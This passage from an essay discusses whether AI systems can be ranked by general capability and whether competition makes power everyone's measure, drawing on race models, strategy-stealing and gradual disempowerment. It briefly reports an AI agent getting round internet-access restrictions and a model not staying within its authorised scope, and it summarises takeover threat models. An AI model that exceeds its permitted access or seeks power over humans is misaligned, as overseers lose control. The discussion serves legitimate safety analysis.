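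Scores could also rise together because a company with more money can buy more data, hire more specialists and train its next model on mathematics, law and programming all at once. Each skill might then improve separately, just as a rich school can have a good orchestra and a good swimming team without either helping the other. The choice of tests would strengthen the pattern, since people tend to write benchmarks for work that customers pay for, and companies train their models on similar work. Both explanations predict a large common factor, so we can't use its size to choose between them.

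Tasks that played no part in training or in the choice of benchmarks would be a better test. Researchers could ask beekeepers, lacemakers and speakers of small languages to set problems from their own lives, and keep the problems secret until the systems had been built. If the systems ranked in nearly the same order on each group's problems, the ranking would depend little on the aims of the people who usually write benchmarks. If the order changed from one group to the next, general capability would be closer to a summary of what the industry's customers want. ARC-AGI-3 is a step towards such a test because its games are unfamiliar, but it covers only one kind of problem, and companies can prepare for it once they have seen examples.

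The evidence so far supports ranking AI systems for many ends when the gap between them is wide. A system that is far ahead on reading, mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't yet know what she will need. Goldblum and colleagues' findings also give some reason to expect that skills carry over between fields. But the evidence doesn't support a complete ranking of the leading systems, because a different mix of tests or a different harness can change their order.

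Companies also train their systems to refuse certain requests, such as help with breaking into computers or making weapons. An investigator testing her own firm's defences may get more help from a weaker system that answers than from a stronger one that refuses. A laser cutter, by contrast, will cut any flat shape its owner draws.

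## Whether rivalry makes power the measure for everyone

A company that does not care how its AI systems score on general capability may still have to make them more capable if its competitors do care. Countries are in a similar position with weapons and industry. If those who neglect certain means keep losing to those who acquire them, these means could become the measure of success for everyone, whatever their ultimate ends. Technical superiority could then be measured without choosing ends, weighting them or drawing them at random.

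The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2015) developed this into a theory he called military–economic adaptationism. He used it to explain technological determinism, the view that technology largely follows its own path and shapes society. In his theory, people choose between techniques, but military and economic competition limits which choices last. If a society turns down a better weapon or a more productive kind of factory, its rivals may conquer it or take its markets, or its leaders may see the danger and copy the rivals in time. In either case, the more competitive technique spreads. Ellul's account relied on specialists to calculate the one best way, but Dafoe's mechanism can work even if everyone calculates badly, because competition eliminates those who choose worst.

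Dafoe thought that how well such a theory fits depends largely on the scale of the study. Two researchers can reach different conclusions and both be right about what they studied. One who examines how a town chose its trams will mostly find the wishes of councillors, engineers and passengers, while one who compares continents over five centuries will find fewer lasting differences, because competition has had time to reduce them.

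Competition also has to reach the society in question. For two centuries Japan's rulers kept most foreigners out and had little need to keep up with European guns. In 1863 British warships bombarded the city of Kagoshima, and ten years later Japan was conscripting a modern army.

Dafoe treats his theory as a special case of a broader one, in which pressures other than war and trade can also determine which techniques last. A religious community, for example, may keep a tool for centuries because it suits the community's rules. The argument for power as a common measure therefore holds only where military and economic pressure is stronger than the rest.

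Military competition may favour general means over specialised ones. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) examines how general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, affect armed forces. Such a technology keeps improving, has many kinds of use across many industries, and becomes more valuable as people adapt other technologies to it. Screws don't qualify because they only fasten things, even though nearly every industry uses them. Factories gained little energy efficiency when owners merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The main gains came later, when owners rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor.

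Ding and Dafoe argue that the military effects of such technologies are broad, slow and partly indirect. Armed forces used electricity for wireless, searchlights, submarines and aiming guns, and electricity also raised the output of the factories that supplied them. The forces that gained most could draw on a strong civilian electrical industry. Russia's forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but the country's electrical industry was too weak for them to take full advantage of electrification. Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

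A generator that powers a gun factory can also light a hospital, so a government that cared only about war and one that cared only about health would both have had reason to build it. Here military rivalry pushed governments towards something useful for most other ends too. But that depended on electricity and the wars of the time, and competition could also push governments towards things useful only for competing.

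### Two tests on historical data

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested whether rivalry between states speeds up the adoption of technology. Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and their governments often obstruct it under pressure from firms and workers that could lose from it. Milner and Solstad expected governments to resist this pressure more when falling behind other countries was dangerous.

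They also expected more danger when many countries were of similar strength. In their mathematical model, a much weaker country backs down in a dispute, so extra strength matters most against opponents near one's own level. A country that gains five points of strength can overtake a quarter of its possible opponents if they are spread evenly over 20 points, but only a twentieth if they are spread evenly over 100.

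Milner and Solstad followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They compared the yearly growth in units per person with how concentrated the world's military and industrial resources were in a few states. On average, use grew by about 4.3 per cent a year. When the concentration of resources was one standard deviation lower, a fairly ordinary change, it grew by 5.6 per cent, about 31 per cent faster. The relation was about 20 per cent stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which they thought least useful against a foreign rival.

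The study has more than 80,000 observations but at most 188 separate values for concentration, one for each year. Milner and Solstad therefore also compared concentration with the world's average adoption in each year. The relation remained, and concentration alone accounted for about two fifths of the variation in average adoption. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. They accept that such a test can't prove causation. They measured each state's resources with the same equally weighted index that Carroll and Kenkel found so poor at predicting who wins disputes, although the result held when they removed steel and energy from the index.

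Their example of Swedish railways suggests how rivalry can settle a dispute about ends. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament rejected proposals for state funding. Some opponents said that railways might spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and parliament soon voted for large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. People had known about the military uses of railways for years, but defence had become urgent. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on building railways.

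The railways also cut the cost of freight by more than half, so merchants gained from a decision the government had made for defence. The landowners may still have been right that railways were bad for them. Parliament acted without disproving this, because the war had given it a reason that outweighed their objections.

Milner and Solstad studied how quickly countries adopted new technology and set aside the question of why some technologies spread faster than others. Their findings support Dafoe's claim that rivalry makes societies adapt, but don't establish that it makes them all adapt in the same direction.

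Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, address that question more directly. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each of 373 societies had, covering 35 regions and almost 10,000 years before the Industrial Revolution. They combined these records into one score for each region and century, and looked for conditions that predicted the score a century later.

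The best predictors of a region's score, apart from its earlier score, were the size of the world's population, how near the region was to the Silk Routes across Asia, whether it had iron and cavalry, and whether societies with related languages had advanced weapons. A society's population, territory and sophistication of government made no detectable difference. Regions also became more alike. The first to share ten or more of the technologies with another region did so between 3000 and 2500 BCE, and more did so over time.

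Societies with very different customs and beliefs ended up with similar weapons, as Dafoe's theory would lead us to expect over long periods. But Turchin and colleagues did not measure competition directly, and they list this as future work. A region near the Silk Routes had more dangerous neighbours, but news of inventions also reached it sooner. They also couldn't distinguish societies that copied their neighbours' weapons from those conquered by neighbours who brought the weapons with them. Even if rivalry explains the whole pattern, we would most expect it to do so for weapons. People who face iron-tipped arrows need armour whatever else they want, but they don't need to build houses the way their enemies do.

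Other evidence suggests that competitive pressure is weaker than determinists suppose. The Scholar's Stage, a blog on history and strategy, argues that governments often push through reforms in peacetime, for economic or legal reasons, and that some modern states stay weak despite terrible wars. The weak states are harder for Dafoe to explain, because if they survive for decades without adapting, competition is not eliminating them.

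The essay *No True Scotland* collects surprising differences between the technologies of premodern societies and concludes that there were more viable paths than we would naively assume. The Inca, for example, ran a large empire without wheeled vehicles. A determinist could point out that the empire fell to a small Spanish force in the 1530s, though smallpox and a civil war contributed a good deal to its fall.

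### Two sides with different ends

Rivals with different goals can end up pursuing the same means. Suppose an abbey and a port lie on the same river. The abbey cares only about how many days a year its monks can spend in prayer, and the port only about how many cargoes it ships. Either can raise a militia. This takes labour away from prayer or shipping, but an armed side can collect tolls from an unarmed one.

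| | Port does not arm | Port arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Abbey does not arm** | 300 days, 90 cargoes | 150 days, 110 cargoes |
| **Abbey arms** | 320 days, 40 cargoes | 220 days, 60 cargoes |

If the port stays unarmed, the abbey gets 320 days by arming and 300 by not arming. If the port arms, the abbey gets 220 days by arming and 150 by not arming. So the abbey should arm whatever the port does. The port should arm too, since it gets 110 cargoes instead of 90 if the abbey is unarmed, and 60 instead of 40 if the abbey is armed. But if both arm, each gets less than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

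This reasoning does not require comparing the value of a day of prayer with that of a cargo. An adviser who knew that the table had this pattern could tell either side to arm without asking what it cared about. But the pattern depends on what each side cares about. If the port's tolls paid for the monks' food, for example, the abbey might prefer a rich neighbour to a poor one.

A small change in the figures would also change the advice. Suppose a militia costs more than the tolls bring in, so that the abbey would get only 290 days if it alone armed, and the port only 85 cargoes if it alone did. Each side then does best by arming only if it expects the other to arm. Rivalry no longer forces them to build militias. They will build them only if they don't trust each other to stay unarmed, and an inspector who could reassure them both might be enough to prevent it.

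### A race to build the first powerful AI

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its care, and the fastest team wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

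A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader takes care *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by taking slightly less than *s* − Δ. The runner-up would then expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *es* exceeds Δ. The leader can therefore set its care as high as Δ/*e* without losing the race, or take full care if Δ/*e* is 1 or more.

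With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's level of care is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If *e* is 0.4, the chance falls to 50 per cent. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can take full care.

More teams can make the race more dangerous because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. If enmity is complete and capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the lead averages one third with two teams and one sixth with five, so the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 per cent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. As with the hail forecast for the two farmers, information can do harm when other people react to it.

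The teams' ends enter the model through *e*. Two teams with very different ends could have little reason to hurry if each could accept the other's success. Rivalry makes speed their shared measure to the extent that their ends conflict, so the measure depends on those ends. The model also assumes that the first team to finish takes everything. If second place were worth nearly as much, a team would gain less by taking risks.

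### How AI developers reasoned in 2026

Some decisions by AI companies in 2026 followed similar reasoning. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, the leader in the model takes only as much care as its lead allows.

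In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed itself to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. A company would probably lose little ground to its rivals by admitting evaluators but could lose a lot by slowing down alone, so we would expect a company in a race to take the first step by itself and wait for others before slowing down. Altman's promise suggests that some of the companies may be closer to the second version of the abbey and the port, in which each side holds back if it expects the other to.

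Others saw no need for a general slowdown. ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, reported that Mark Zuckerberg had implied as much, citing Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety and security. The Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Such statements are weak evidence of motives, since a company that wants to carry on has good reason to mention its rivals. Some company decisions fit a simple race less well. In late September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported that it had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. OpenAI didn't wait for its competitors to do the same. But a system that goes beyond its owner's instructions may add little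 to the owner's power, so these decisions don't show that OpenAI would give up an advantage it could control.

### Useful to each but not to all

In the first table, a militia is useful to each side whatever the other does, yet both are worse off when both have one. The value of a *positional good* to its holder depends on having more of it than others do. If one bidder for a house receives an extra 100,000, she is more likely to get the house. If all the bidders receive it and are willing to spend it, the price rises by 100,000 and the same person still wins. Money is only partly positional, because it also buys bread, and bakers can make more bread when more people want it.

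Power is also partly positional. If Ruth and her brother share a screen, they can't both have what Tarsney calls absolute power over which film is on it, because one might choose a comedy while the other chose a western. If each has a screen, both can have absolute power over what they watch, and Ruth loses nothing when her brother gets more films. So whether one person's power reduces another's depends on whether they are trying to control the same thing. A vaccine increases everyone's power over a disease, and only someone who wanted other people to be ill would lose by it.

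The conflict is greatest for an agent that wants power over everything. According to Tarsney, one reason people fear AI systems that seek power is that such a system might best secure its position by killing or enslaving the humans who could threaten it later.

The proofs about extra options can hold for each of a hundred people separately but fail when all hundred act on them. If every country doubles its army, each is better off than if it alone had held back, but none is necessarily safer than before, and all have paid for the soldiers. A list of convergent instrumental goods therefore doesn't show that a world with more of them serves people's ends better.

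### Whether every end can compete equally well

The argument from rivalry would be easier to accept if people could compete equally well whatever their ends. People with any values could then gather power now and decide later how to use it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, examined this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory, where it is sometimes possible to show that a player is at no disadvantage because she could copy any winning strategy her opponent had.

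Christiano imagined a world where people control 99 per cent of the resources and an AI with goals they don't share controls 1 per cent. If people can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence, they should keep about 99 per cent of the influence. He was concerned with *flexible* influence, which people can use later for whatever they turn out to want.

He also described ways the assumption might fail. It may be harder to build an AI that does what people want than one that doesn't, so people couldn't copy the other side's strategy as easily. Human bodies are fragile, and protecting them takes resources that a machine could use to grow. The argument also works best when one side's loss is always another's gain. If some outcomes are terrible for people but don't matter to the AI, it can make threats that people can't make in return.

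Patience also makes a difference. Suppose two funds start with 100 each and earn 5 per cent a year. The first reinvests everything. The owners of the second want music in their own lifetimes, so they spend two percentage points of each year's return on concerts. After 50 years the first fund has about 1,150 and the second about 440, so the second's share of the total has fallen from a half to just over a quarter. But its owners have had 50 years of concerts, which a measure of influence leaves out.

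The philosopher Nick Land went much further in *Against Orthogonality* (2013). He rejected Bostrom's separation of intelligence from final goals and held that the drives Omohundro described "exhaust the domain of real purposes". In his view, nature has produced final ends only by exaggerating things that began as means. Curiosity, for example, may have started as a way of finding food. If Land is right, agents that want anything else will eventually lose to those that want only to survive, grow and become more intelligent, and no other ends will last.

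But an end can come to differ from the means it grew out of. People probably evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar fed their ancestors, yet many now drink sweetened water with no calories. Christiano's argument suggests another reply. An agent that wants to build cathedrals in a million years has as much reason to gather resources now as one that wants only to grow. The two behave alike, so competition can't favour either until the first begins to build. Land could answer that the builder will then lose, but by that time it may have no rival to lose to, because one side may have won or all may have agreed to stop competing.

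Even if only agents that wanted to grow eventually survived, that would show which ends tend to last, not which are better. Someone who loved cathedrals would still have no reason to think a universe without them was better.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a more immediate way competition could work against human ends. Economies and governments have served people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work more cheaply, a firm or country that replaces people will gain an advantage over those that don't. People would then have less money to spend and less ability to pressure governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence in one area would worsen losses in others, and that people could permanently lose most of their influence without any AI system trying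 to seize it.

During the twentieth century, a government that wanted a strong army needed a large, healthy and educated workforce, so rivalry gave it a reason to build schools and clinics. If machines could do the work and the fighting, that reason would disappear, and rivalry could then favour spending less on people.

The argument depends on AI replacing human work almost entirely, and on nobody changing the rules. A government could, for example, tax the machines and give people the proceeds. But if the tax slowed growth, competition would also put pressure on that government, and it might need an agreement with its rivals before introducing the tax.

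### What the winner is better at

A contest produces a winner without anyone having to agree on ends, but the history of gunpowder suggests that winning doesn't show which side had the better methods overall. Gunpowder weapons originated in China, and armies throughout Eurasia used them expertly, but by the 1700s Europeans dominated the technology. Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, argues that competition alone can't explain why they pushed it further than anyone else. He explains their lead with a model of a tournament, a contest in which rivals spend heavily to win a prize.

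Other rulers fought just as hard, but often against different enemies. Early guns worked well against walls but much less well against mounted archers. The pressure to win therefore gave rulers who faced the steppe reason to improve their cavalry, and those who faced their neighbours' castles reason to improve their cannon. Baldwin's point that what counts as a resource depends on who is to do what applies to rivalry too.

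*Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, a Montreal Review article on Hoffman's book, calls the European breakthrough "as narrow as it was lethal". From the late Middle Ages, Western productivity in making and using weapons rose much faster than the economy as a whole. A historian who judged general technical superiority by who won battles would therefore have overestimated Europe's lead in everything else.

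Even a victory in battle may not show which side had the better weapon. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, has published the view that, apart from nuclear weapons, no new weapon has changed the balance of power until an army built it into a new system of tactics. If so, armies with the same rifle can get very different results, and the outcome of a battle is evidence about the rifle, the training and the tactics together.

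Rivals who disagree about everything else can still rank some means the same way. While the abbey and the port are arming against each other, each is better off with a cannon that fires further for the same cost and trouble, whatever else it wants. But they need the cannon because each has adopted the end of not losing to the other. If they signed a treaty that both trusted, they would have no more use for the cannon, even though it would still fire just as far.
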